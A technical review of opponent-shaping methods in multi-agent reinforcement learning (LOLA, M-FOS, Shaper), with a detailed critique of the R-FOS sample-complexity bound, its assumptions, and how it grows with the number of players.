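# Opponent Shaping: Its Sample Complexity and Its Extension to Many Players

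## How one agent can shape another agent's learning

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to increase those rewards. When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's behaviour becomes part of the data from which the others learn. A shaping agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence how the others will update their policies. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the paper that started this line of work, uses "opponent" for any other agent, whether rival or partner, though "co-player" is the more neutral term.

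Researchers developed these methods in two-player games, most of them very small. That left open how much experience a shaping agent needs to shape well, and whether shaping still works against several co-players at once.

### Why naive learners end in mutual defection

The standard test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. In a single round, a player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and both do worse than if they had cooperated.

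When the game is repeated, a player can make its moves depend on what happened before. The best-known such strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players each get −1 in every round. If the game goes on indefinitely, mutual tit-for-tat and mutual unconditional defection are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Game theory therefore does not determine which equilibrium a pair of learning agents will reach.

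Simple learning agents usually end up in mutual defection. After each episode (a run of rounds), a naive learner changes its policy slightly in the direction that would raise its own return if the co-player's policy stayed fixed. Policies are random at the start of training, so on average the co-player's moves do not reward cooperation, and defecting gives a higher return. Both learners therefore drift towards defection. Once each defects no matter what the other does, neither can do better by changing its own policy. Over 50 training runs, the naive learners of Foerster and colleagues averaged −1.98 per round. Larger policies can fail in the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model on the game as naive learners, and these also ended up in mutual defection.

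A naive learner does not account for how its co-player's policy changes in response to its own. Suppose one player always plays tit-for-tat against a naive learner. The naive learner earns 0 for its first defection and −2 for each round of defection after that, while steady cooperation earns −1 a round. If the game has enough rounds left, the naive learner's updates move it towards cooperation, and the tit-for-tat player ends up with −1 a round instead of −2.

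An agent can profit from a learner through friendly reciprocity, but also through extortion. In 2012 Press and Dyson proved that the iterated game contains extortion strategies, which they called "zero-determinant" because they derived them from a property of determinants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes how the extortioner answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only most of the time. The two players' payoffs then lie on a straight line that favours the extortioner. The co-player still does best by cooperating, but each point it gains brings the extortioner more than a point.

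### LOLA: one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues turned this reasoning into a learning rule, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A naive learner maximises its return against the co-player's present policy. A LOLA agent maximises its return against the policy that the co-player will have after its next update:

$$V^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2\big),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

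Here $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the parameters of the two policies. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. $V^1$ and $V^2$ are the two players' expected returns, and $\Delta\theta^2$ is the step the co-player would take as a naive learner with step size $\eta$.

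The co-player's update $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, because what the co-player learns depends on how the first agent plays. The LOLA agent differentiates through this update. It computes how a small change in its own policy would alter the co-player's next update and how that would change its own return, then adds the resulting term to the ordinary gradient.

With exact derivatives, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues also put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81.0% for LOLA pairs and 20.8% for naive pairs. The 20.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the naive pairs' average return of −1.98, which leaves almost no room for cooperation, so the returns are safer evidence than the tit-for-tat probabilities.

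LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it cannot accept a loss now to steer the co-player toward more profitable behaviour fifty updates later. It also needs the co-player's parameters, or an estimate of them. Foerster and colleagues compared these two cases in the Coin Game, a small grid world in which an agent that takes a coin of the co-player's colour makes the co-player lose two points. LOLA agents with access to the parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to infer the parameters from observed play.

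The third difficulty is that the extra term in the gradient contains a second derivative, which in most games an agent can only estimate, noisily, from sampled play. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, sampling lowered the average payoff of LOLA pairs to −1.17 and raised the standard deviation across runs from 0.19 to 0.34. Garcia Segura and colleagues judge that several later refinements of LOLA share its core limitations.

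### The meta-game of M-FOS

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, dropped the derivative through the co-player's update. Their method, M-FOS, makes the co-player's learning part of the environment of a second, larger game. The game that the players actually play, such as the prisoner's dilemma, is the inner game. The larger one is the meta-game, and one step of it runs like this:

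1. The shaping agent observes the meta-state, which consists of the policies that all players used in the last episode. Where the policies are too large for this, as with neural networks, it observes the record of play instead.
2. It chooses a meta-action: the inner-game policy that it will use in the next episode.
3. The players play the episode. The shaping agent's return from it is its reward for the meta-step.
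4. The co-players update their policies by their own learning rules, which produces the next meta-state.

After a set number of meta-steps (100 in the small matrix games), the players start again from fresh policies. M-FOS adjusts its meta-policy, the rule that turns meta-states into meta-actions, to raise the total reward over the whole run. An early sacrifice can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to more reward much later. The shaping agent needs no formula for the co-player's update because it can learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects the co-player. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) state in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that as long as the co-players' learning algorithms stay constant, shaping is an ordinary single-agent problem to which standard reinforcement learning can be applied.

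M-FOS only partly removes LOLA's need for access to the co-player. Lu and colleagues let M-FOS see the co-player's policy directly in the matrix games, and it relied on past play alone only in the Coin Game.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. When a LOLA agent played the naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.30 and the naive learner −1.52. M-FOS did better than it would have under mutual cooperation, and its opponent did worse than if it had defected in every round, which guarantees at least −2. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the naive learner's slow updates, which do not reach the best reply in one step. M-FOS alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection, and the naive learner adapts too slowly to keep up. The degree of exploitation depends on how the meta-policy is trained. The −0.51 came from the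 better of two training methods. With the other, a genetic algorithm, M-FOS averaged −0.745 and the naive learner −1.69.

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents against each other, which they call meta-self-play. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. M-FOS doesn't make this assumption, and its agents averaged −1.01, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. However, the training schedule helped them. Each M-FOS agent at first met only naive learners, and the share of M-FOS partners then rose gradually to 100%. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point, so they showed cooperation only for M-FOS combined with that schedule.

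### Shaper: one network with a longer memory

In larger games, M-FOS uses two neural networks. One summarizes the last episode, and the other plays the inner game with that summary as an additional input. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pair with a single recurrent network and names the resulting algorithm Shaper. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a summary of what it has observed so far, and updates it at each time step.

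Shaper trains in trials, each made up of many episodes. The co-player learns after every episode, while Shaper's parameters stay fixed throughout the trial. Shaper's hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when the trial ends. Training then updates the parameters based on the trial's total reward, using evolution strategies. This method tests many slightly altered copies of the network and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well.

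Shaper's parameters do not change within a trial, so it can respond to the co-player's learning only through its hidden state. Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in this memory. History is what has happened in the current episode, which a strategy such as tit-for-tat needs. Context is what happened in earlier episodes of the trial, which contains evidence of how the co-player learns.

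Matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, shows why a shaping agent needs memory. One player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so a co-player can soon learn to beat any fixed bias toward one face. In the iterated version, Shaper averaged 0.9 per round against a naive learner, out of a possible 1. The Good Shepherd, an earlier method whose agent remembers at most one round, averaged 0.0.

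In a prisoner's dilemma with episodes of finite length, Shaper got −0.1 per round and its naive co-player −2.8, almost the most lopsided result the payoffs permit. In the same setting, M-FOS got −0.6 and its co-player −2.3. In a grid-world version of the dilemma, where players walk about collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, Shaper got 22.44 per episode and its naive co-player 21.49, roughly four times the 5.56 that two naive learners each got. Shaper scored well in both games, but its co-player did so only in the second. A shaping agent's own score is therefore a poor guide to global welfare, the combined payoff of all players.

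### Two studies of the limits of shaping

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), presented at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on multi-agent security, extends Shaper to games of three to five players. It examines whether a shaping agent still improves the group's outcome as the number of co-players grows, and what happens when several players shape at once. Its main measure is global welfare.

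The study has a looser connection than one might expect with the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford, the group of Jakob Foerster, LOLA's first author. Alexandra Souly led the work from University College London. Timon Willi and Chris Lu of FLAIR are among the seven authors, and Foerster is not. (The paper's header lists Willi under University College London and Akbir Khan under Oxford, apparently a slip. The Shaper paper has them the other way round, and Willi's Oxford thesis, *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (2026), thanks Foerster as supervisor.)

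The other study concerns how much experience an agent needs to learn in the meta-game. Each meta-step requires at least one full episode of the inner game and a learning update by every co-player, and M-FOS needs many meta-steps. Part of this need may be specific to M-FOS. Meulemans and colleagues argue that its update rule gives too much weight to the current episode compared with later ones, which makes learning inefficient. But any method that learns in the meta-game must gather experience there, so it is useful to know how the amount grows with the size of the inner game.

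An algorithm's sample complexity is the amount of experience it needs before its policy is near-optimal with high probability. Theorists usually state it as a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. One chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ (the "approximately") and a failure probability $\delta$ (the "probably"). The theorem then gives a number $N$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm's policy has an expected return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible at all but at most $N$ time steps. The guarantee does not specify when those exceptions occur.

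In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sought such an $N$ for M-FOS, the first analysis of this kind for any opponent-shaping method. According to a note on the first page, the research was done at FLAIR, and Foerster is the last author. The work first appeared as an ICML 2023 workshop paper, *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, by Kitty Fung, Qizhen Zhang, Lu, Willi and Foerster. Jia Wan joined them for the full version, which appeared in May 2024 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The standard theorems assume discrete states and actions, but the meta-states and meta-actions in M-FOS are continuous. Fung and colleagues therefore built a table-based version, R-FOS, and proved a bound for it.

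## R-FOS and the proof of its sample bound

The standard theorems do not apply to M-FOS because their bounds depend on the numbers of states and actions, and M-FOS has infinitely many of both. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, its meta-state is a list of ten probabilities and its meta-action is a list of five. A learner almost never sees the same list twice, so it cannot collect statistics about any particular list.

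Earlier analyses of opponent shaping assume that one can differentiate through the game, which M-FOS does not do. Fung and colleagues judged that the assumptions behind results on reinforcement learning in continuous spaces do not apply to M-FOS either. They therefore changed the algorithm so that a standard theorem would apply to it.

In R-FOS, every inner-game policy is a Q-table, which holds an estimate of the return from taking each action in each state. With a one-round memory, the prisoner's dilemma has five states and two actions, so each player's table has ten entries. The co-players are Q-learners. After each move, they shift the entry for that move towards the reward they received plus the best value they expect next. The shaping agent's meta-policy is also a table, with one entry for each pair of meta-state and meta-action. To keep this table finite, Fung and colleagues round meta-states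 and meta-actions to points on a grid. The R-MAX algorithm then fills in the table.

### How R-MAX explores

Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced R-MAX in 2001 for Markov decision processes, problems in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. For each pair of state and action, R-MAX records how often the agent has tried it, the rewards received and the states that followed. Once the agent has tried a pair $m$ times, the pair counts as known, and R-MAX models it using the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state. It treats every other pair as if trying it gave the maximum reward forever. The agent always takes the best action according to this model. It therefore seeks out unknown pairs, unless the known ones already offer close to the best possible long-term reward.

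Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$, R-MAX acts more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimally on at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\right)$$

time steps. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor (a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value), and the tilde hides logarithms.

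Each pair can lead to any of $S$ next states, and estimating that many probabilities well enough takes about $m = S/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ trials. There are $SA$ pairs, so the agent can visit unknown pairs at most about $S^2A/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ times. Strehl and colleagues prove only that whenever the agent's policy is clearly suboptimal, it has a chance of roughly $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ of reaching an unknown pair within about the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The agent may therefore take many poor steps before each such visit, which accounts for the remaining factor of $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2)$.

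R-FOS runs this procedure in the meta-game:

1. The shaping agent looks up the present meta-state and picks the meta-action with the highest value in its table.
2. It plays $K$ episodes of the inner game with the chosen policy, and the co-players update their own policies.
3. If it has tried this pair fewer than $m$ times, it records the return and the next meta-state.
4. When a pair reaches $m$ trials, the agent recalculates the values of all known pairs. It repeatedly replaces each value with the average reward plus $\gamma$ times the best value expected at the next meta-state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.05, this takes 53 sweeps through the table.
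5. After a fixed number of meta-steps the environment resets, but the agent keeps its table and its counts.

Fung and colleagues' pseudocode initialises every entry of the value table to zero, which would defeat the method if taken literally. Rewards in the analysis are never negative, and step 4 changes only the values of known pairs. Suppose the agent tries one meta-action $m$ times in some meta-state and receives some reward. That entry becomes positive while the others stay at zero, so the agent never tries another meta-action there. The version of R-MAX that Strehl and colleagues analysed starts each entry at an upper bound on its true value, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ if no tighter bound is known. Fung and colleagues' own definitions also give the maximum reward to pairs tried fewer than $m$ times, so the zero is probably a slip, and their proof concerns the optimistic version.

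### The grid and the two kinds of meta-state

The grid is an example of an $\varepsilon$-net, a finite set of points such that every point of a space lies within a fixed distance of one of them. Fung and colleagues call this distance $\alpha$ to distinguish it from the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In a space of $D$ dimensions with grid spacing $\lambda$, the points farthest from the grid points are the centres of the cells, so $\alpha=\lambda\sqrt{D}/2$. A ball of radius $R$ needs at most $(2R/\lambda+1)^D$ grid points.

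They treat two cases, which correspond to the two versions of M-FOS. In Case I, the meta-state consists of the Q-tables that all $n$ players used last. If the inner game has $|S|$ states and each player has $|A|$ actions, one table has $q=|S||A|$ entries, and the meta-state consists of $nq$ numbers. Fung and colleagues scale the inner game's rewards so that no Q-value exceeds 1, which means that all the tables fit in a ball of radius $\sqrt{nq}$. The grid then has at most

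$$\left(1+2\sqrt{nq}/\lambda\right)^{nq}\ \text{meta-states and}\ \left(1+2\sqrt{q}/\lambda\right)^{q}\ \text{meta-actions.}$$

The size of the inner game appears in the exponent because each additional table entry is an additional dimension of the grid.

In Case II, the meta-state is the record of past play. The inner game is discrete, so the records are already countable and need no grid. There are $(|S||A|)^{nh}$ possible records, where $h$ is the total number of inner-game time steps in a run (episode length times number of meta-steps). The meta-action is still a Q-table and uses the same grid as before.

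### The six steps of the proof

The proof links the policy that R-FOS learns to the best possible policy in the original, continuous meta-game through a chain of intermediate games.

1. Fung and colleagues replace the continuous meta-game $M$ with a gridded one, $M_d$. The shaping agent may choose only grid points as meta-actions. Within each cell of the meta-state space, rewards and transition probabilities are constant, fixed by their values at the cell's grid point.
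2. From $M_d$ they construct an optimistic game. Pairs tried at least $m$ times behave as in $M_d$, and all others loop back to themselves with maximum reward.
3. R-FOS does not know the true rewards and probabilities of the known pairs, so it estimates them from its records. The policy it learns is the best one for this estimated version of the optimistic game.
4. The theorem of Strehl and colleagues now applies, with the grid counts in place of $S$ and $A$. It bounds the number of meta-steps on which the learned policy falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best policy in $M_d$.
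5. The best achievable values in $M$ and $M_d$ differ by at most $\mathcal K\lambda/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\mathcal K$ depends on how smooth the meta-game is. This result comes from the theory of computing solutions to known control problems, and involves no learning. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, analysed how much computation such problems take, and Fung and colleagues cite the pair's 1991 paper for this step.
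6. It remains to compare how one and the same policy does in the two games. If their rewards and transition probabilities differ only slightly, so do the policy's returns, although errors accumulate over time. The difference is at most $\mathcal L_R\alpha/(1-\gamma)+\gamma K_p\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\mathcal L_R$ limits how fast the reward can change between nearby points, and $K_p$ plays the same part for the transition probabilities.

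Adding the results of steps 4, 5 and 6 gives the final guarantee. With $V^*_M$ for the best possible value in the original meta-game and $V^{\mathcal A_t}_M$ for the value of R-FOS's policy at meta-step $t$,

$$V^*_M-V^{\mathcal A_t}_M\ \le\ \varepsilon+\frac{\mathcal K\lambda}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\mathcal L_R\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma K_p\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ on all but a limited number of meta-steps. With $q=|S||A|$ as before, that number in Case I is

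$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\left(1+2\sqrt{nq}/\lambda\right)^{2nq}\left(1+2\sqrt{q}/\lambda\right)^{q}}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\right),$$

and in Case II it is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{q^{2nh}\left(1+2\sqrt{q}/\lambda\right)^{q}}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\right).$$

The 2 in each leading exponent comes from the $S^2$ in the R-MAX bound. The intermediate theorem for Case II in the main text omits it, but the final theorem and the appendix of Fung and colleagues have it. (Their final theorem for Case II also halves the last error term, without explanation.)

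The three extra terms are an additive distance from the optimum, although the abstract describes the learned policy as close to optimal "apart from a constant factor". They come from the rounding, so more experience does not reduce them. Only a finer grid does, and that requires more samples. Since $\alpha=\lambda\sqrt D/2$, keeping $\alpha$ fixed in a larger game requires a smaller $\lambda$. The number of meta-states then grows like $(D/\alpha+1)^D$ with $D=n|S||A|$, so both the base and the exponent increase with the size of the game.

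### What the bound comes to in the prisoner's dilemma

Fung and colleagues do not evaluate the Case I bound for a particular game. The following arithmetic is an added illustration, not theirs, and it ignores constants and logarithms. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, $|S|=5$, $|A|=2$ and $n=2$. A coarse grid with $\lambda=0.5$ has up to

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{20}}{0.5}+1\right)^{20}\approx 3\times10^{25}$$

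meta-states and $(2\sqrt{10}/0.5+1)^{10}\approx 2\times10^{11}$ meta-actions. The product $S^2A$ is about $10^{62}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the denominator contributes another factor of $10^9$, for a total of about $10^{71}$ meta-steps. In a three-player version where each player remembers everyone's last move, $|S|$ rises to 9, and $S^2A$ alone reaches about $10^{183}$.

Even this would not give a useful guarantee. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1 per meta-step, every policy's value lies between 0 and 10. If the shaping agent's reward can range from the worst payoff to the best, $\mathcal L_R$ is at least 1, because no two Q-tables differ by more than 1 in any entry. The distance $\alpha$ is about 1.1 for the meta-state, so the term $\mathcal L_R\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ alone is at least 11, and a guarantee of coming within 11 of the optimum rules out no policy.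 A grid ten times finer would cut the rounding terms to a tenth but raise $S^2A$ to about $10^{111}$.

Much of the size comes from choices made for the convenience of the proof. The Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so with a spacing of 0.5 each entry needs only three grid values: 0, 0.5 and 1. This covers the tables just as closely as the grid in the proof, which fills a far larger ball, and it lowers $S^2A$ from $10^{62}$ to $3^{50}$, or about $7\times10^{23}$. Q-tables are also a wasteful way to describe behaviour. A player who always takes the higher-valued action has only $2^5=32$ ways of playing the game, while the grid offers the shaping agent some $2\times10^{11}$ meta-actions. (The co-player's exact values do matter, because they determine how soon it will switch.)

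The choice of learner also contributes to the size of the bound. Strehl and colleagues give a bound of $SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$ for another algorithm, Delayed Q-learning. This bound is linear in the number of states and comes to about $10^{49}$ on the original grid, instead of $10^{71}$.

Case II avoids the grid of meta-states, but its $S^2A$ grows with the length of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, it grows by a factor of $10^4$ per round and exceeds Case I's after 13 rounds. For comparison, M-FOS trained on runs of 100 meta-steps. Case II's formula also overcounts the possible records. The players share one state, which in this game is just the last round's moves, so each round multiplies the number of records by 4 rather than the formula's 100.

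### How well the assumptions fit

Fung and colleagues list eight assumptions. The first four make the R-MAX theorem applicable:

- Both the inner game and the meta-game have a finite length.
- Inner-game rewards lie between 0 and one divided by the episode length.
- The meta-game discounts future rewards, and the inner game does not.
- The inner game has discrete states and actions.

Most of these are harmless. Any bounded payoffs can be shifted and rescaled without changing which policy is best. The finite length is harder to reconcile with the analysis by Strehl and colleagues, which measures value over an infinite horizon, whereas an R-FOS run stops and resets. Fung and colleagues address this only by noting that $1/(1-\gamma)$ is still an upper bound on the value.

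The other four assumptions connect the gridded game to the continuous one:

- The meta-reward is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in meta-state and meta-action.
- The transition probabilities are Lipschitz-continuous as well.
- The set of available meta-actions varies smoothly with the meta-state. This holds trivially, because the shaping agent may choose any policy at any time.
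- The next meta-state has a bounded probability density, so that the probability is spread out and never piles up on a single point.

The Q-learning co-players in the experiments of Fung and colleagues violate the smoothness conditions because they always take the action with the highest value. When two values are nearly tied, a tiny change in either can flip the action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can move the shaping agent's payoff from −1 to −3, and no Lipschitz constant allows such a jump. The flip also changes which table entry the co-player updates next, so the transitions jump too. A co-player that mixed its actions, with probabilities that varied smoothly with the values, would satisfy the conditions. But the closer it came to always taking the highest-valued action, the larger the Lipschitz constant would be, and the finer the grid would have to be.

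The bounded-density condition is a more serious problem. When players in the matrix games of Lu and colleagues update on exact gradients, the next policy is a fixed function of the current ones, so all the probability is on one point. The condition also fails for a Q-learner that explores at random, because a finite episode of a discrete game can unfold in only finitely many ways and so can produce only finitely many new Q-tables. In Case I the condition fails regardless of the co-player, because the next meta-state includes the policy the shaping agent has just used, which is the meta-action and therefore known with certainty.

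Steps 5 and 6 depend on these conditions, so the proof as written does not link the gridded game back to the original one for Case I with Q-learners. A repair would need a smoothness condition on where the next meta-state lands instead of on its density. Step 4 does not need the density and holds for R-MAX running inside $M_d$.

The proof's use of step 4 has a gap, however. The theorem bounds R-MAX's loss in the gridded game $M_d$, but R-MAX runs in the continuous game $M$. In $M$, two visits to the same cell can start from different Q-tables, and what happens next depends on the table. The records for that cell then mix several distributions, whereas the R-MAX theorem requires repeated draws from one. If the meta-game is smooth, the distributions within a cell are similar, and an additional error term, which Fung and colleagues do not include, might close the gap.

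Case II avoids this problem because it has no cells of meta-states, but only if past play fully determines how the co-players will behave. This condition holds when the co-players start each run from the same known tables, but it may not hold when the starting tables are random, as the starting policies were for M-FOS in the matrix games.

The analysis also covers only the shaping of naive learners, and Fung and colleagues leave the case of two shaping agents to future work. This restriction matters because R-MAX stops recording a pair after $m$ trials and relies on the averages from those trials from then on. A naive learner's update rule stays the same from one run to the next, so the averages remain valid. But a second shaping agent would keep revising its meta-policy, so the first agent's averages would no longer describe how its co-player behaves.

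## The Matching Pennies test and what the bound shows

Fung and colleagues ran R-FOS on a single game, a one-shot version of matching pennies with one state and two actions. An episode is one round, in which the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. Each meta-step is one episode followed by an update of the co-player.

They report that even for this game, the Case I value table did not fit in memory. The table's size depends on the grid spacing, which they do not give. Their counting formulas give about 290,000 entries for a spacing of 0.5, which would fit in a laptop's memory, and about 2.4 billion for a spacing of 0.1. They could not run R-FOS on the larger games from the M-FOS study.

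They therefore tested a reduced form of Case II. The meta-state holds only the $h$ most recent moves instead of the full record, and the meta-action is heads or tails instead of a Q-table.

The co-player is a Q-learner that always plays the side with the higher estimated value. The appendix of Fung and colleagues gives a discount factor of 0.8. To improve performance, the shaping agent uses Boltzmann sampling, which picks higher-valued actions more often but does not always pick the best one. The results are averages over three random seeds.

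With windows of 2, 3 and 4, the shaping agent's reward levelled off after about $16^3$, $16^4$ and $16^5$ episodes, or roughly 4,100, 65,500 and 1.05 million. The leading term of the Case II bound is $(|S||A|)^{2nh}$, which is $2^{4h}=16^h$ for this game, so each extra step in the window should multiply the required experience by 16. Fung and colleagues conclude that the experiment agrees with the theory.

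### What the factor of 16 measures

The bound and the experiment match only in their rate of growth. If the window gives $4^h$ meta-states, the R-MAX bound with $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows about 8 billion poor meta-steps at $h=2$, about two million times the 4,100 episodes the agent took. The theorem also counts the steps on which the policy is clearly suboptimal, while the experiment records when the reward curve flattens. $h$ is the length of a whole run in the theorem but the length of a memory window in the experiment.

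It is also unclear whether 16 is the right prediction for the program that Fung and colleagues ran. They put the number of meta-states at $2^h$, which fits a record of one player's moves. The R-MAX bound grows with the square of the number of meta-states, so this would give a factor of 4 each time $h$ increases by 1. A factor of 16 requires $4^h$ meta-states, with both players' moves recorded in each of the last $h$ rounds. Their general formula for Case II counts both players, but their description of the experiment does not. Imprecise readings of the curves cannot explain the difference, because a factor of 4 per step would mean a 16-fold increase between $h=2$ and $h=4$, and they observed a 256-fold one.

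The growth also depends on $m$, the number of trials that R-MAX requires for each pair. With two meta-actions, the agent needs $2m$ trials for each meta-state. If $m$ is the same for every window, the total grows by a factor of 4 per step with $4^h$ meta-states and by 2 with $2^h$. If $m$ grows in proportion to the number of meta-states, as in the theorem, the factors are 16 and 4. The observed growth therefore fits a program that recorded both players' moves and raised $m$ with the size of the table. Fung and colleagues do not report $m$, but they report setting the length of each run to $10m$ times the number of meta-states, so the available experience also grew with the table.

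On this reading, the factor of 16 comes from R-MAX's exploration schedule. R-MAX would need about as many trials to fill the same table if the co-player chose each move by tossing a coin, even though such a co-player can't be shaped.

Exploiting this co-player takes very little memory. Suppose its two estimates start at zero and it plays heads whenever they are equal. If it loses with heads, that estimate drops below the other, so it plays tails next. If it loses again, the estimates are equal and it returns to heads. A co-player that loses every round thus alternates between heads and tails, and a shaping agent that remembers only the co-player's last move can win every round. The 256-fold increase in training therefore came from enlarging the memory well beyond what the best play requires. A longer memory may still have some use during learning, because a mistake by the shaping agent breaks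 the pattern for a while.

The experiment never varied the inner game's state-action space, although Fung and colleagues also describe it as showing that sample complexity grows exponentially with that space. The game had one state, two actions and two players throughout. In the Case II bound, the only factor exponential in $|S||A|$ is the number of meta-actions on the grid, and the experiment replaced that grid with two choices.

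A three-player version would test how the bound depends on the number of players. With one state and two actions, the leading term is $4^{nh}$, so each extra step of the window should multiply the experience needed by 64 instead of 16. At a fixed window of two, adding the third player should multiply it by 16. Even this would only test how R-MAX behaves on larger tables.

### An upper bound for one algorithm

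The theorem of Fung and colleagues gives an amount of experience that is sufficient for R-FOS under their assumptions. It does not show that R-FOS needs that much, let alone that every shaping algorithm does. To show that shaping is exponentially hard, one would have to prove that for any algorithm, there is some meta-game of the relevant kind on which it needs at least that much experience. Fung and colleagues do not prove such a lower bound.

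There is good evidence that the bound far exceeds what shaping requires in small games. M-FOS learned to exploit naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the Case I bound on a coarse grid is about $10^{71}$ meta-steps. M-FOS has no guarantee, but it can generalise. A neural network that has learned to respond to one co-player policy will usually respond in much the same way to a similar one, whereas R-MAX has to learn about every cell of its grid separately.

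A lower bound for smooth continuous decision problems in general would not settle the question either. Such a bound depends on the hardest problems in the class, which can be constructed so that experience in one region doesn't help in another. Meta-games have more structure, because a naive learner applies the same short update rule everywhere. An agent that worked out the rule and its step size from a few updates could predict the rest. A lower bound for shaping would have to hold for meta-games with this structure. It would also have to bound the experience needed, whereas Chow and Tsitsiklis studied computation.

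### Growth with the number of players

Fung and colleagues describe their bound as exponential in the number of agents, which is correct if the number of inner-game states stays fixed. In many games, however, that number grows with the number of agents. Suppose each of $n$ players has two actions and remembers what everyone did in the last round. The inner game then has $2^n$ states for the possible outcomes of that round, plus a starting state, so each Q-table has $q=2(2^n+1)$ entries. The exponent in the Case I count of meta-states, $nq$, therefore grows exponentially with $n$, which makes the bound doubly exponential in the number of players.

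In games where payoffs depend only on how many players cooperate, a player may need to remember only its own last move and the number of others who cooperated. This shorter record has $2n+1$ states instead of $2^n+1$. The table below compares the two records on a grid with spacing 0.5. It is an added calculation, like the earlier one for the prisoner's dilemma, and $S^2A$ is again the number of meta-states squared times the number of meta-actions.

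| Players | $nq$, everyone's last move | $S^2A$ | $nq$, own move and count | $S^2A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | $10^{62}$ | 20 | $10^{62}$ |
| 3 | 54 | $10^{183}$ | 42 | $10^{137}$ |
| 4 | 136 | $10^{504}$ | 72 | $10^{245}$ |
| 5 | 330 | $10^{1333}$ | 110 | $10^{388}$ |

Counting cooperators makes the exponent grow roughly with the square of $n$, but the bound is still far beyond any feasible amount of training. With the shorter record, a player also can no longer tell which of the others defected. If the co-players are interchangeable, the shaping agent can further reduce the number of meta-states by ignoring which of them holds which Q-table. With five players, this reduction is at most a factor of 24, which is negligible at this scale.

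These figures describe a guarantee for a table-based learner. They do not predict how a neural network such as Shaper will perform against several co-players.

### Steering with more knowledge or more power

Other theoretical work obtains much better results by assuming more about the learners or by giving the agent that steers them additional tools. The paper closest to ordinary shaping is *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025). One player, the optimizer, repeatedly plays a matrix game against a learner whose payoffs it does not know, and it can influence the learner only through its own moves. The learner has "no regret", which means that its average payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

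The optimizer aims for the Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a fixed mixture of actions when the learner plays its best reply. Earlier work showed that an optimizer who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general without that knowledge. They construct two games that look the same to the optimizer. For any strategy the optimizer might use, there is a no-regret learner against which it does well in one game and loses a constant amount per round in the other. An optimizer that knew which game it was in could steer the learner in either, so the obstacle is that a learner can conceal its payoffs.

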